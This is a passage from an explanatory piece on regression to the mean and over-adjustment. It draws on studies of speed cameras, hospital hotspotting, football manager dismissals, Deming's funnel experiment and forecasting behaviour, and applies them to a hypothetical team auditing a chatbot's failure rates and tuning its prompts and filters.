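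To separate luck from danger, they used a method called empirical Bayes, which shrinks each site's record towards the figure one would expect for a road of its type:

estimated count = α × predicted count + (1 − α) × observed count

The predicted count comes from a statistical model of similar roads, based on traffic, length and the number of junctions. The weight on the prediction, α, is 1 / (1 + predicted count / K). K is smaller when similar roads differ more in their true accident rates, and a smaller K gives more weight to the site's own record.

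For ordinary single-carriageway main roads, Mountain and her co-authors used a K of 1.9. Suppose the model predicts six accidents in three years and a site has had 12. Then α is 0.24 and the estimate is 10.6, so most of the excess is probably real. If the model predicts one accident and a quiet site has had two, α is 0.66 and the estimate is 1.3. Both sites had twice the predicted number, but the quiet site's record contains far less information. An evaluator then compares the number of accidents after the camera was installed with the estimate, adjusted for trend, instead of with the count from before.

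*The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras* (Allsop, 2010) reviews the evaluation of the national programme, in which Mountain and Maher applied the same method to 216 urban sites. More recently, Newcastle University statisticians assessed mobile camera vans for York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership's *Road Safety Enforcement Reviews* (2025). Their review also gives the results of their earlier studies in the same area and in Northumbria.

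| Evaluation | Outcome | Fall before correction | Fall credited to cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain and colleagues, 62 fixed cameras | Fatal and serious accidents | 34% | 11% |
| Allsop, 52 fixed urban sites | Fatal and serious collisions | 39% | 24% |
| Allsop, 164 mobile urban sites | Fatal and serious collisions | 52% | 18% |
| York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership, 56 sites in Northumbria | Casualties | 32% | 7% |
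| York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership, 22 local sites, 2011–2014 | Casualties | 28% | 20% |
| York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership, 49 local sites, since 2013 | Casualties | 38% | 36% |

(Allsop's figures in the third column already allow for the national trend, so the whole of the difference there is regression.)

The correction accounts for nearly all of the fall in Northumbria but almost none of it in the latest North Yorkshire study. The North Yorkshire correction may be small because the study used five years of data before each camera instead of two or three, and because the police had chosen some sites in response to residents' worries, not casualty records. The statisticians also based their prediction on earlier records of the camera sites, while the Northumbria study used a separate pool of roads.

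The method's weak point is its choice of comparison roads. Allsop argues that the national correction was probably too large. It adjusted crash rates at the camera sites towards the average for all main urban roads in six counties, but engineers and police officers had picked those sites from a longer list because they had a history of speed-related crashes. Their true rates were probably above that average. If so, some of what the method treated as bad luck was real danger, and the correction understated the cameras' effect. Allsop quotes another analyst who was willing to allow for regression to the mean but complained of lacking an appropriate mean to use.

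Allsop therefore looked for a check that did not need a model. Six local partnerships gave him figures for the three years before the baseline period, when the sites with available data recorded 757 fatal or serious collisions or casualties. The national trend would have reduced that to about 681 in the three-year baseline period, but the sites recorded 910. The sites got cameras because of their records in the baseline period, and about a quarter of that period's count was excess of a kind that usually fades. For all injuries, the excess was only 8%. The six areas may not be typical, and a few of the roads may really have become more dangerous, but the result is close to what the model-based correction implied.

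The check also suggests a simpler way to evaluate such schemes, which TransportXtra's *If we want safer roads we need higher standards in casualty data analysis* calls the "four time periods" method. It separates the years that led to a site's selection from earlier years and from any gap between selection and the camera's installation, so the baseline excludes the selection years.

After allowing for regression, Allsop still concludes that cameras work, and judges that they spared around 1,000 people from death or serious injury in the year to March 2004. But the correction can affect which remedy looks best. Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2005), in *Are speed enforcement cameras more effective than other speed management measures?*, found that road humps and similar features cut injury accidents by 44%, twice as much as cameras, and that only these features had a significant effect on fatal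 and serious accidents. An authority that judged its cameras by the raw fall in serious accidents could easily have missed this. Uncorrected figures were common. Transport Scotland, for example, acknowledged that its annual camera bulletins, which began in 2010, had made no allowance for trend or regression.

### High-cost patients

Health services have applied the idea of hot spots to people. In the United States, 5% of the population accounts for half of health spending, so a programme that kept a few very heavy users out of hospital could save a lot of money. But heavy use is often temporary. Linden describes three groups of patients, each with a different chronic illness, over two years in which their insurer ran no programme for them. In each group, the fifth who cost the most in the first year averaged between $20,000 and $27,000 that year and between $7,000 and $10,000 in the second.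 The fifth who cost the least went from under $300 to between $4,700 and $8,000.

The best-known programme of this sort was in Camden, New Jersey. Nurses, social workers and health workers from the Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers visited patients after they left hospital, went with them to appointments and helped them apply for benefits. The programme won national attention and federal money to expand to other cities. The evidence for it was a before-and-after study of 36 patients and a comparison of 149 patients with matched controls.

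The Coalition then agreed to a randomised trial. Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, randomly assigned 800 hospital patients to the programme or to usual care. Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3% of the programme's patients and 61.7% of the control group had been readmitted.

To enter the trial, a patient needed at least one other hospital admission in the previous six months, so the share with an admission beforehand was 100% by definition. Afterwards, the share was 62% among patients in the programme, a drop of 38 percentage points. It also fell by 38 points in the control group, which got none of the programme's help. Without the control group, the programme would have looked very successful.

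The choice of baseline matters just as much. When Finkelstein and her co-authors compared the six months after enrolment with the period from 12 to 18 months before it, the treated patients' chance of a hospital stay had risen by 29 percentage points. The same programme could therefore look like a large success or a large failure, depending on which months served as the baseline. Admissions rose steeply in both groups in the six months before enrolment and fell steeply afterwards, because people tend to enter such programmes during a crisis.

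The trial rules out anything close to a 38-point effect, but it does not prove that the programme was worthless. Its margin of error allows for a reduction of up to 6 points in readmissions, and it did not measure other benefits, such as better relationships with doctors. The staff also struggled to reach people quickly. Only 28% of patients got both a home visit within five days and a doctor's appointment within seven, as the Coalition had intended. A faster service might have done better.

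Weaker studies show the same pattern. Lynch, Wajnberg and colleagues (2016), in *Implementation Science Workshop*, describe a New York clinic for patients who were often in hospital. Among the 94 patients who met its formal threshold for heavy use, average admissions fell by 54% in six months, from 2.4 to 1.1. Among another 77 who joined without meeting the threshold, they fell by 29%, from 0.7 to 0.5. The clinic may have helped the heaviest users most, but regression would also produce a larger fall in the group that started higher. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that the two explanations are hard to separate without a control group. A commentary published with the paper cites a study of about 1,650 heavy users, of whom only 28% still qualified a year later.

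### Forty product areas

None of this evidence comes from AI teams, but the same arithmetic applies whenever people take a noisy count for each of several units and act on the worst. Suppose a company's assistant serves 40 product areas, such as billing, returns and passwords. The areas' true failure rates average 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The team audits 500 conversations per area each quarter. In one audit, an area has a failure rate of about 3.5% (17 or 18 failures). The team wants to know what rate to expect for that area in the next audit if it changes nothing.

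Two readings from the same area share its true rate but not its sampling noise. The correlation between them is therefore the part of the variance that comes from true differences between areas, divided by the total:

weight = variance of true rates / (variance of true rates + sampling variance)

The variance of the true rates is 0.5², or 0.25. The sampling variance of a 2% rate in 500 conversations is 0.02 × 0.98 / 500, which is 0.392 in squared percentage points. The weight is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.392), or about 0.39, and it goes into the regression formula in place of the correlation:

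expected next reading = 2% + 0.39 × (3.5% − 2%) ≈ 2.6%

The area's measured failure rate should fall by about a quarter even without a fix. This estimate uses empirical Bayes again, with the average of all the areas in place of the prediction for similar roads. If the team rewrote the area's prompt and the next reading were 1.8%, failures would seem to have halved, but a reading that low would come up about one time in five without any change.

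The area's true rate is probably lower than its reading, but there is about a 90% chance that it is above the 2% average, so the area is a reasonable place to start work. When all areas have equal samples, shrinking their readings toward the average does not change their order.

Unequal samples do alter it. An area with only 100 audited conversations and a 5% failure rate has a weight of 0.11 and an expected next reading of 2.3%. One with 2,000 conversations and a 3% failure rate has a weight of 0.72 and an expected reading of 2.7%. A dashboard sorted by raw percentage would send the team to the smaller area first. The same thing happens at the other end of the list, where small areas tend to have the best figures. (Choosing the best-scoring of several prompts carries a similar risk.)

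More data from each area reduces the problem. Linden recommends selecting on the average of several readings, which divides the sampling variance by the number of readings. If the area had averaged 3.5% over four quarters, the weight would be 0.72 and the forecast 3.1%, provided nothing had changed in the meantime. However, users would keep encountering the failures while the team waited for more data.

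In practice the team would not know the variance of the true rates. It could estimate it by subtracting the 0.39 due to sampling from the variance of the 40 readings, about 0.64. With only 40 areas, the estimate could easily come out at 0.1 or 0.4 instead of 0.25, which would make the weight 0.2 or 0.5.

Allsop's objection applies here too. If the area at 3.5% handles disputed payments, and areas with similarly difficult questions average 3%, the forecast is about 3.2%, and most of its excess over the company-wide average will last.

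The method can also hide a sudden fault. Suppose a faulty release breaks one area and its reading jumps to 8%, or 40 failures in 500 conversations. The formula would forecast 4.3%, which is far too low, because it assumes that the area is like the others in the group and that their true rates are seldom more than a point from 2%. An area with a true rate of 3% would almost never produce 40 failures. When a reading is that extreme, the team should drop the assumption and look for the fault.

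## How a chance recovery gets credited to the intervention

The New York police credited the fall in shootings to the officers they had sent into the zones. If chance produced some or all of such a recovery, the people who take credit for it come to believe their intervention worked better than it did, and they are likely to act on that belief the next time the number worsens.

### The flight instructors

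*On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973) describes the best-known example, a flight school whose instructors followed psychologists' advice to praise every well-flown manoeuvre. After some experience, the instructors said the psychologists were wrong, because cadets who received high praise for a difficult manoeuvre usually did worse on the next attempt.

The instructors had probably seen this correctly, but they were wrong to blame the praise. A pilot's flying varies from one attempt to the next and skill improves slowly, so a worse attempt is likely to follow an exceptionally good one whatever the instructor says. Kahneman and Tversky add that people normally reward good behaviour and punish bad behaviour, so regression alone leaves them "most often rewarded for punishing others, and punished for rewarding".

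This is an anecdote, not an experiment. Kahneman and Tversky say only that the problem arose in the experience of one of them. They give no scores or count of manoeuvres, and they mention no cadets who flew without feedback. The story has changed in the retelling. Their 1973 account covers only praise, while a later version of theirs, quoted by ScienceBlog, adds that cadets improved after harsh criticism of a rough landing. *Mean and Regressive* (Farrell, 2010) retells the story from a book by Justin Fox, with a veteran instructor objecting to a speech Kahneman gave to the Israeli Air Force in the mid-1960s. *The Regression Effect*, a Duke University course page, calls it "a study". The anecdote shows how the mistake can arise, but it can't show how common the mistake is or rule out that praise made some cadets careless.

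Kahneman is said to have answered the instructors by drawing a circle on a blackboard and having each officer throw chalk at its centre twice, facing away from the board (Farnam Street, 2015). Those who did very well on the first throw tended to do worse on the second, and those who did very badly tended to improve, with no praise or scolding in between.

### Why a recovery seems to need a cause

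A recovery seems to need a cause only if you didn't expect it, and Kahneman and Tversky found that even people with statistical training often fail to expect regression to the mean. They told 108 graduate students in psychology that a randomly chosen person had scored 140 on an IQ test, and that a score is the sum of a true score and a random error. They then asked for a range that the students were confident contained the true score. Because 140 is far above average, the error had more likely raised the score than lowered it, so the range should have extended further below 140 than above it. Only 24 students gave such a range, while 73 centred theirs on 140 and 11 shifted theirs upward.

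Experience did not correct this either. Officers who assessed candidates for the Israeli army's officer school predicted the final grades of more than 200 successful candidates. They knew from research that the correlation between their predictions and the grades was only about 0.2 to 0.4. With a correlation of 0.3, the predictions should have varied about 30% as much as the grades. They varied almost exactly as much as the grades did, except that the officers predicted too few failures.

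Kahneman and Tversky also put the flight instructors' puzzle to their graduate students, and none of them suggested regression. Some proposed that praise doesn't work on pilots or makes them overconfident, and others doubted that the instructors had seen what they reported.

### What an operator learns from a filter that does nothing

Suppose an operator can tighten or loosen a chatbot's content filter, and that neither change affects the weekly failure rate. The weekly readings are independent of one another. The operator tightens the filter after every reading in the worst tenth. The chance that the next reading is better is then:

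1 − (0.10 / 2) = 95%

We can see why by ranking all possible readings from best (0%) to worst (100%). A reading in the worst tenth ranks between 90% and 100%, or 95% on average. The next reading is equally likely to fall at any rank, so on average it has a 95% chance of beating a reading in the worst tenth. If the operator loosens the filter after every reading in the best tenth, the next reading has a 95% chance of being worse, by the same reasoning.

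The operator therefore concludes that strictness works and leniency does harm, although neither had any effect. The record will look convincing, because after ten tightenings there is about a 60% chance that an improvement immediately followed every one.

Real counts can tie from one week to the next, but this makes little difference. In the audit of 500 conversations with a true failure rate of 2%, a count of 15 or more failures occurs about one week in 12, and the next count is lower 95% of the time. A count of five or fewer occurs about one week in 15, and the next count is higher 95% of the time. If bad weeks partly persist, the false lesson is weaker. When readings follow a bell curve with a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive weeks, the chance that a bad week is followed by a better one falls from 95% to about 84%.

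Even a harmful change can look like an improvement this way. Suppose tightening the filter makes it block some good answers, which raises the true failure rate from 2% to 2.4%. If the team tightens only after failure counts of 15 or more, the next count will still be lower about 84% of the time. Over ten tightenings, the count would fall eight or nine times, instead of nine or ten if the rate had stayed at 2%, and few people would notice the difference.

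### Dismissed football managers

Professional football clubs often respond to a bad run in a similar way, by dismissing the manager, and their results usually improve afterwards. To find out whether the dismissal helped, researchers compare these cases with similar slumps in which the club kept its manager.

Van Ours and van Tuijl (2014), in *In-Season Head-Coach Dismissals and the Performance of Professional Football Teams*, examined coach changes over 14 seasons of the top Dutch league. Teams' performance improved after a change of coach, but it also improved in a comparison group where the coach was not replaced. Van Ours and van Tuijl concluded that replacing the coach did not improve the team.

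Van Ours (2026), in *Dust in the Wind*, repeated the exercise for the seven seasons from 2018/19 to 2024/25, when clubs replaced 31 of 126 managers mid-season. He measured each slump using bookmakers' odds, which account for the opponent and home advantage. A win earns three points and a draw one, so a team with a 50% chance of winning and a 25% chance of drawing should expect 1.75 points. He added up how far each club had fallen short of these expected points since the start of the season.

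He also used expected goals, which estimate how likely an average player is to score from each chance, given details such as its distance and angle. Flepp explains in *Luck vs. skill* that a match in the top European leagues has only about 2.7 goals on average and is often decided by a single goal, so luck has a large effect on the result. Shots are much more common than goals, so they give a steadier picture of how well a team played. Van Ours converted the expected goals for and against each team into the points its play deserved.

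For each dismissal, he looked for a point in another season when the same club had been about as disappointing on the two measures combined but had kept its manager. The table shows the change in points per match after slumps with and without a dismissal.

| Measure, per match | Gain after a dismissal | Gain when the manager stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Points, allowing for bookmakers' expectations | 0.27 | 0.34 |
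| Points deserved from play, allowing for bookmakers' expectations | 0.10 | 0.12 |

A club that looked only at its own record would have seen a gain of 0.21 points a match, or about seven points over a 34-match season. But clubs that kept their managers gained at least as much. No difference between the two groups is statistically significant, so the larger gains in the last column do not show that dismissals are harmful.

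These results also do not show that dismissals never help. The margin of error around the difference in the second row allows for a benefit of up to about 0.2 points a match, or roughly one extra win over half a season. That could decide whether a club near the bottom stays in the league. The clubs also did not choose at random which managers to keep. A board may dismiss a manager because the players have stopped listening to him, and keep one whose team has only had injuries. In that case, the teams that dismissed their managers would have recovered less on their own than the teams that kept theirs, and the comparison would understate the benefit of dismissal.

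Studies that match clubs in other ways reach similar conclusions. In *Does Replacing a Manager Improve Performance?*, Maximiano (2017) compared teams that fired their coach with teams that had the same recent record and a similar probability of firing theirs. Teams won more, scored more and conceded fewer goals under a new coach, but the matched teams improved too, and the apparent benefit disappeared in the comparison. In *Special ones?*, Bryson, Buraimo and colleagues (2023) used data from four countries and reweighted the comparison group to resemble the clubs that had changed coach. They found little if any positive effect, whether the coach was dismissed or left by choice.

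### Bad luck and bad play

Dismissals could have no effect on average even if some of them helped. In *The Performance Effects of Wise and Unwise Managerial Dismissals*, Franck and Flepp (2021) used expected goals to separate slumps in European football where the team had played badly from slumps where it had played better than its results and had mostly been unlucky. They compared clubs that dismissed their manager with clubs that went through the same kind of slump and kept theirs. The clubs that changed manager improved more than the comparison clubs only when the team had played badly.

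If this is right, boards should look past results before they act, but most seem not to. Van Ours (2025), in *For What It's Worth*, studied 264 dismissals in the five biggest European leagues over eight seasons. In every league, poor results in the last three matches made a dismissal more likely, even after allowing for how well the team had played in those matches. The quality of recent play had a clear separate effect only in Germany.

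In 223 of the 264 cases, the team's last three results had been no better than its play deserved. After those dismissals, clubs gained between 0.24 points a match in France and 0.42 in Germany compared with earlier in the season. In the other 41 cases, recent results had been better than the team's play deserved, and the change ranged from a loss of 0.03 points in England to a gain of 0.37 in Germany. Each league had only five to eleven such cases, so these figures are too uncertain for a firm contrast, but they are consistent with regression to the mean. Results that understate a team's play have more room to recover, so a board that compares only results before and after a dismissal may be most impressed when the dismissal followed bad luck.

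The football studies measure the recovery but not what the boards believed about it. A board may act mainly for show, like the basketball coaches who change a line-up after a narrow loss. In Erasmus School of Economics' *Sacking a manager mid-season usually pointless, says Jan van Ours*, van Ours says "It is worse to do nothing," pointing out that directors have failed if they do nothing and the slump continues.

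Replacing a manager with someone who is probably no better can also be rational. *Dust in the Wind* gives a simple model in which managers' abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a club earns nothing if its manager falls below some minimum. If the minimum is 0.6 and the present manager is known to be at 0.55, the club will earn nothing by keeping that manager. A newcomer averages only 0.5 but has a 40% chance of clearing the minimum. A club facing relegation may be making this sort of bet. An engineering team may have a similar reason to try an unproven fix when a system is failing so badly that leaving it alone is unacceptable. In both cases, the decision to act may be sound even if a later recovery is only weak evidence that the action worked.

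### How one intervention leads to a stronger one

False credit matters most when it affects what people do next. Suppose a filter has mild, medium and strict settings, none of which does anything, and its operator moves up one setting after every reading in the worst tenth. After the first move, the next reading has a 90% chance of falling outside the worst tenth. If it does, the mild setting will appear to have worked, and the operator will probably use it again.

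In the other 10% of cases, a second very bad reading follows. The operator could conclude that the filter has no effect, or that the mild setting was too weak and switch to the medium one, which has the same 90% chance of seeming to work. If it does, the operator has seen the mild setting fail and the medium one succeed, which looks like evidence that a stronger setting has a larger effect. But the operator is just crediting whichever setting happened to be in place when the bad run ended.

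Loosening the filter rarely gets a fair trial. The operator is most likely to try it after a very good reading, when the next one will probably be worse. (A later section deals with safety thresholds that only ever tighten.)

Only part of this sequence has been measured directly. The football comparisons show that results recover without a dismissal, and the simulated police zones show the same for crime. When asked about the flight instructors, Kahneman and Tversky's students missed regression and looked for other explanations. The next two steps, repeating an intervention because it seemed to work and strengthening it because it seemed too weak, are inferences from those findings. They are plausible, since people generally repeat what appears to succeed, but none of these studies followed the same people long enough to observe either step, and none included people who run AI systems.

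Some of the football evidence counts against escalation. Van Ours cites a study of Spanish football by De Dios Tena and Forrest, which found that a club was less likely to replace its manager if it had already done so earlier in the season. If boards escalated after every disappointment, we would expect a second dismissal to be more likely. However, dismissing a manager is expensive and public, and a club that has just chosen a new one may be reluctant to admit a mistake. Adding a sentence to a prompt takes almost no effort, so escalation may be easier with prompts, but this has not been tested.

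### What a comparison group adds

Some interventions do work, and a team that has learned about regression could wrongly dismiss a good fix. Replacing a baseball manager during the season may be an intervention that works. In *Maybe The New-Manager Bounce Is Real After All*, Paine compared the later records of teams that did this with a forecast that already allowed for regression. After the new manager's first month, the teams won 47.9% of their remaining games, against a forecast of 45.8%, or about two extra wins per 100 games. Paine points out that the clubs had probably made other changes at the same time, so the manager may not deserve all of the credit. Also, if the teams were a little better than the forecast assumed, they would have beaten it under their old managers too.

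A comparison group, like the one in the Camden trial, avoids the need for such a forecast:

estimated effect = change with the intervention − change without it

For the Dutch football clubs, the difference is 0.21 − 0.38, or −0.17 points a match, instead of a gain of 0.21. The subtraction removes regression if the two groups were equally likely to recover on their own. It also removes anything else that affected both groups, such as an easier run of opponents.

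AI teams can often make this comparison more easily than football clubs, because they can run two versions of a system at once. Suppose the audit team writes a new prompt after its week of 17 failures, but gives it only to a randomly chosen half of users. The next week it audits 500 conversations from each half and finds nine failures with the new prompt and ten with the old one. The new prompt seems to have prevented eight failures when compared with the previous week, but only one when compared with the old prompt in the same week, and chance could easily produce a difference that small.

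Random assignment does not remove the noise in the two counts. Even if the prompts were equally good, the difference between the counts would have a standard deviation of about 4.4. If the new prompt cut the failure rate from 2% to 1.5%, the team would need about five months of such audits for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. Large effects can be detected much sooner. If a faulty release had raised the failure rate to 6% and a rollback brought it back to 2%, the team should expect about 30 failures in the half still on the faulty release and 10 in the half rolled back. One week would probably be enough to show that the rollback worked, though a team facing a fault that serious might reasonably roll back for everyone at once.

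The same check is useful in tests before release. *Regression Effects*, a text on experiments with computer programs, describes a researcher who runs a program on 100 test problems, modifies it, and then, to save money, tests the new version only on the ten problems where the old version scored worst. If the scores contain any random element, scores on those ten will tend to improve even if the modification is useless. The researcher could find out how much by running the old version on the same ten problems again. A program that always gives the same answer would get the same scores, and any improvement in the new version would be real for those problems. But a chatbot's answers often vary between runs, as do an AI judge's grades, so the old version may also score better on its second run.

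## What repeated adjustment does to a stable system

The content filter in the earlier example had no effect, so an operator who kept changing it did no damage. But most real adjustments have some effect, and if operators keep making them in response to noise, the output varies more than if they had left the system alone. Quality engineers call this over-adjustment, and W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician who helped spread Shewhart's methods, called it tampering.

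### The funnel and the marble

Deming demonstrated the problem with a funnel, a marble and a sheet of paper with a target on it. As the Deming Institute describes the experiment, someone drops the marble through the funnel again and again, trying to make it come to rest as close to the target as possible. It never lands in quite the same place, even when the funnel stays still. There are four rules for positioning the funnel:

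1. Keep it over the target.
2. After each drop, move it from its present position by the size of the error, in the opposite direction.
3. After each drop, return it to the target, then move it by the size of the error in the opposite direction.
4. After each drop, put it over the spot where the marble stopped.

Reshef's *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* gives the results of 15 drops along a line, with the same 15 random errors under every rule. The squared distances below are calculated from his figures.

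| Rule | Furthest miss | Average squared distance from target | Compared with rule 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7.6 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 10 | 20.7 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 16 | 84.7 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 7 | 17.8 | 2.3 |

The sixth drop shows what is wrong with Rule 2, even though the rule sounds sensible. The fifth marble had stopped 3 units to the right of the target, so the operator moved the funnel 3 units to the left, correcting for a random error that was not going to happen again. This put the funnel 5 units left of the target. The next random error was also 5 units to the left, so the marble stopped 10 units away. With the funnel over the target, it would have missed by 5.

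Fifteen drops are too few to show the long-run averages. According to Minitab's *Demonstration of the Deming funnel experiment*, rule 2 doubles the variance (the square of the standard deviation), and under rules 3 and 4 the marble eventually wanders away from the target.

### How much each correction costs

Few operators correct the whole of every error. The fraction they do correct is the gain, k. Suppose the system is stable and the noise in each reading is independent of the last. Let s be the distance of the current setting from the ideal one, and e the noise in the current reading. The operator sees s + e and corrects a fraction k of it:

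next s = s − k × (s + e) = (1 − k) × s − k × e

The noise is independent of the setting, so the variances of the two terms add up:

variance of next s = (1 − k)² × variance of s + k² × noise variance

In the long run the variance of s stops changing, so it is the same on both sides. Solving for it gives k / (2 − k) times the noise variance. The next reading also contains fresh noise, which the operator could not have anticipated, and adding that gives:

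output variance = 2 / (2 − k) × noise variance

Full correction (k = 1) is rule 2, and it doubles the variance, which raises the standard deviation by 41%. A gain of 0.3 adds about 18% to the variance and a gain of 0.1 about 5%, so small adjustments to a stable system do little harm. Overcorrection is much worse, with a gain of 1.5 producing four times the noise variance. At a gain of 2 or more, the formula no longer applies because the system is unstable. Each correction then moves the setting at least as far to the other side as it was before, so the effects of old errors never fade.

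Rules 3 and 4 both fail because they carry the whole of the old setting error, s, into the next setting and add the latest noise, e. The next setting is −(s + e) under rule 3 and s + e under rule 4. After n drops the variance is n times the noise variance, so after 100 drops the marble typically lands ten times as far from the target as it would have under rule 1. The rules differ only in the marble's path, which swings more and more widely from side to side under rule 3 and drifts under rule 4.

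Operators follow rule 3 when they forget that the last reading already included an adjustment. For example, a team might start from a filter's default cut-off each week and offset it by last week's error. If last week's setting was too strict and failures were low, the team loosens the filter from the default by the full amount, and the following week it has to tighten it even further. Under rule 4, the operator treats the latest output as the new target. The Deming Institute gives an example of this in its list of tampering: changing a quota to reflect current output. A team makes the same mistake when it accepts last week's failure rate as its new standard.

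Deming also applied the idea to individual defects. A stable process still makes some defective items, and he argued that changing the process in response to one of them only produces more defects. A chatbot with a steady failure rate of 2% would likewise fail more often if its team edited the prompt after each bad answer as though that answer had its own cause.

### A classroom catapult

People who adjust a real device do not follow a rule exactly, and their corrections are imprecise. In *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation*, Shraim (2018) had three student volunteers launch a ball from a tabletop catapult he had set to throw it about 80 inches. At first they left the settings alone. Then he asked them to hit 80 inches and let them adjust the catapult as they liked. Finally, he had them leave the settings alone again but improve their technique, for instance by holding the catapult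 steady and releasing it the same way each time.

The distance between the upper and lower control limits, which reflects how much the throws varied, was 11.1 inches at first. It rose to 28.1 inches when the students made adjustments to aim for the target, although the average moved slightly closer to 80 inches, from 82.1 to 78.9. After the students improved their technique, the distance between the limits fell to 8.9 inches.

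These numbers come from one team, so they are only an illustration. Practice may explain some of the final improvement, but it would have made the rise in the second stage smaller. That rise is larger than rule 2 predicts. Shraim's limits depend on the differences between consecutive throws, and full correction should widen such limits by about 73%, but they grew to two and a half times their original width. The students probably overcorrected, or could not tell how far a given change to the rubber band would move the ball. Someone rewriting a prompt has even less idea how large the effect will be.

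### MacGregor's objection

In the funnel experiment, the system stays where it is when nobody touches it. MacGregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, accepted that active control can increase variance, but argued that this is uncommon in the continuous process industries, where engineers had used active control with excellent results for decades. In an oil refinery, for example, the crude oil varies and equipment gradually fouls. Such a process drifts off target if its operators follow rule 1 and make no adjustments, so they have to keep correcting it.

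The simplest model of such a process is a random walk. In each period the true level takes a small random step up or down, and the next step starts from wherever it has got to. The reading is the true level plus independent noise. Katok, Hyndman and colleagues (2023), in *Replication Report for “Demand Forecasting Behavior”*, give the best gain for this case:

best gain = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4 / W))

W is the variance of one step divided by the noise variance. If W is 1%, the best gain is 2 / (1 + √401), or about 0.095. The operator should correct roughly a tenth of each observed error. The same algebra as before, with the random steps included, gives the output variance for any gain between 0 and 2:

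output variance = (2k + W) / (k × (2 − k)) × noise variance

The table shows the output variance as a multiple of the noise variance.

| Gain | No drift | Step variance 1% of noise variance | Step variance equal to noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 6.32 |
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 3.14 |
| 0.6 | 1.43 | 1.44 | 2.62 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.01 | 3.00 |

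With slow drift, leaving the system alone is better than full correction for about the first 100 periods, which is nearly two years of weekly readings. But after about 11 periods, a gain of 0.1 becomes better than leaving it alone. With fast drift, full correction is much better than a gain of 0.1.

In the weekly audit of 500 conversations, the noise at a 2% failure rate has a standard deviation of 0.63 percentage points. With a ratio of 1%, each weekly step in the true rate would have a standard deviation of 0.063 points. Over a year, these steps would typically move the true rate about half a point from where it began, which seems ordinary for a chatbot whose users and subject matter change. After a count of 17 failures, or 3.4%, the best response would be to aim for a reduction of about 0.13 points rather than the full 1.4-point excess.

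A team can't easily tell whether its own system is stable, like Deming's, or drifts, like MacGregor's. In this example, the difference between readings from consecutive weeks has a variance of 2.01 times the noise variance, compared with 2 for a system that doesn't drift. Even for readings a year apart, the figure is only 2.52. However, a small gain is fairly safe when drift is slow or absent. It adds 5% to the variance if the system is stable, and it keeps the error from growing indefinitely if the system drifts.

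Even when routine compensation works, it can hide a cause that someone ought to remove. For example, if a chatbot's reference documents are going out of date, tightening its filter a little every month may keep the failure rate level while the answers get steadily less useful.

### The gains people choose

Updating a forecast involves the same arithmetic as moving the funnel. If demand is stable and a forecaster moves the forecast by a fraction k of the last error, the variance of the forecast errors is 2 / (2 − k) times the noise variance. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, used this updating rule to measure the values of k that people choose. Students forecast demand for a product in each period, under six combinations of temporary and permanent shocks.

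When demand had no permanent shocks, the best gain was 0, but the students' estimated gain was 0.39. When permanent shocks were four times the size of temporary ones, the best gain was 0.94 and their estimated gain was 0.70. Katok and colleagues repeated these two conditions with 135 students at the University of Texas at Dallas and 139 at the University of Michigan. Without permanent shocks, the estimated gain was 0.37 at Dallas and 0.29 at Michigan. With them, it was 0.79 at both universities.

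This is the system neglect that Massey and Wu found in their urn experiments. Kremer and his co-authors found that it harmed forecasts more in stable conditions, which is consistent with the formulas. A gain of 0.39 adds 24% to the error variance when demand is stable, while using 0.70 instead of 0.94 adds about 7% when demand is volatile. The actual increase in the stable condition was probably less than 24%, because the students also tended to pull their forecasts back toward a long-run level.

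### How often people should adjust

One remedy for people overreacting to each reading is to let them react less often. Most of the evidence comes from an exercise called the newsvendor problem, in which a retailer orders stock before knowing the demand, throws away unsold stock and loses sales if the stock runs out. The best order is above average demand when the profit per unit is high and below it when the profit is low. In experiments, people tend to order too close to the average in both cases.

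Retailers may order too close to average demand partly because they react to the latest result. Bostian, Holt and Smith (2008), in *Newsvendor “Pull-to-Center” Effect*, point out that when the best order is low, the most recent demand will usually have been higher. Suppose demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and the best order is 25. On three days out of four, demand exceeds 25 and the retailer seems to have ordered too little. A retailer who keeps adjusting to the latest day's demand will drift above 25.

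*Learning by Doing in the Newsvendor Problem* (Bolton and Katok, 2008) tested several ways of organising people's experience and feedback, and concluded that these may significantly influence whether people stock the right amount. In one condition, described in the instructions in its online appendix, participants could change their order only once every ten rounds. A later model by Ockenfels and Selten (2015) predicts that making people hold an order for several periods moves the average order toward the most profitable one, which they describe as in line with earlier findings. However, Bostian and his co-authors still found orders too close to average demand when people ordered less often.

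*Is timely information always better?* (Lurie and Swaminathan, 2009) reports four inventory experiments, which found that more frequent feedback lowered performance when demand was noisy. In the first, described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Downside of Real-Time Data*, 76 students managed stock of a perishable product through two 30-day games, placing orders every day, every three days or every six days. Everyone eventually saw the sales for each day. Those who ordered daily made lower profits than the others, particularly when demand varied widely, apparently because they gave too much weight to the previous day's sales.

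In that experiment, the students who got reports more often also ordered more often, so the result can't show which of the two hurt their performance. A later study suggests that frequent information is harmless, and even useful, if people do not change their decision each time. Brokesova, Deck and Peliova (2025), in *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions*, gave participants feedback in nearly continuous time. With enough experience, the tendency to order too close to the average shrank greatly or disappeared. Seeing many results of the same order helped, but the chance to try many different orders did not seem to matter.

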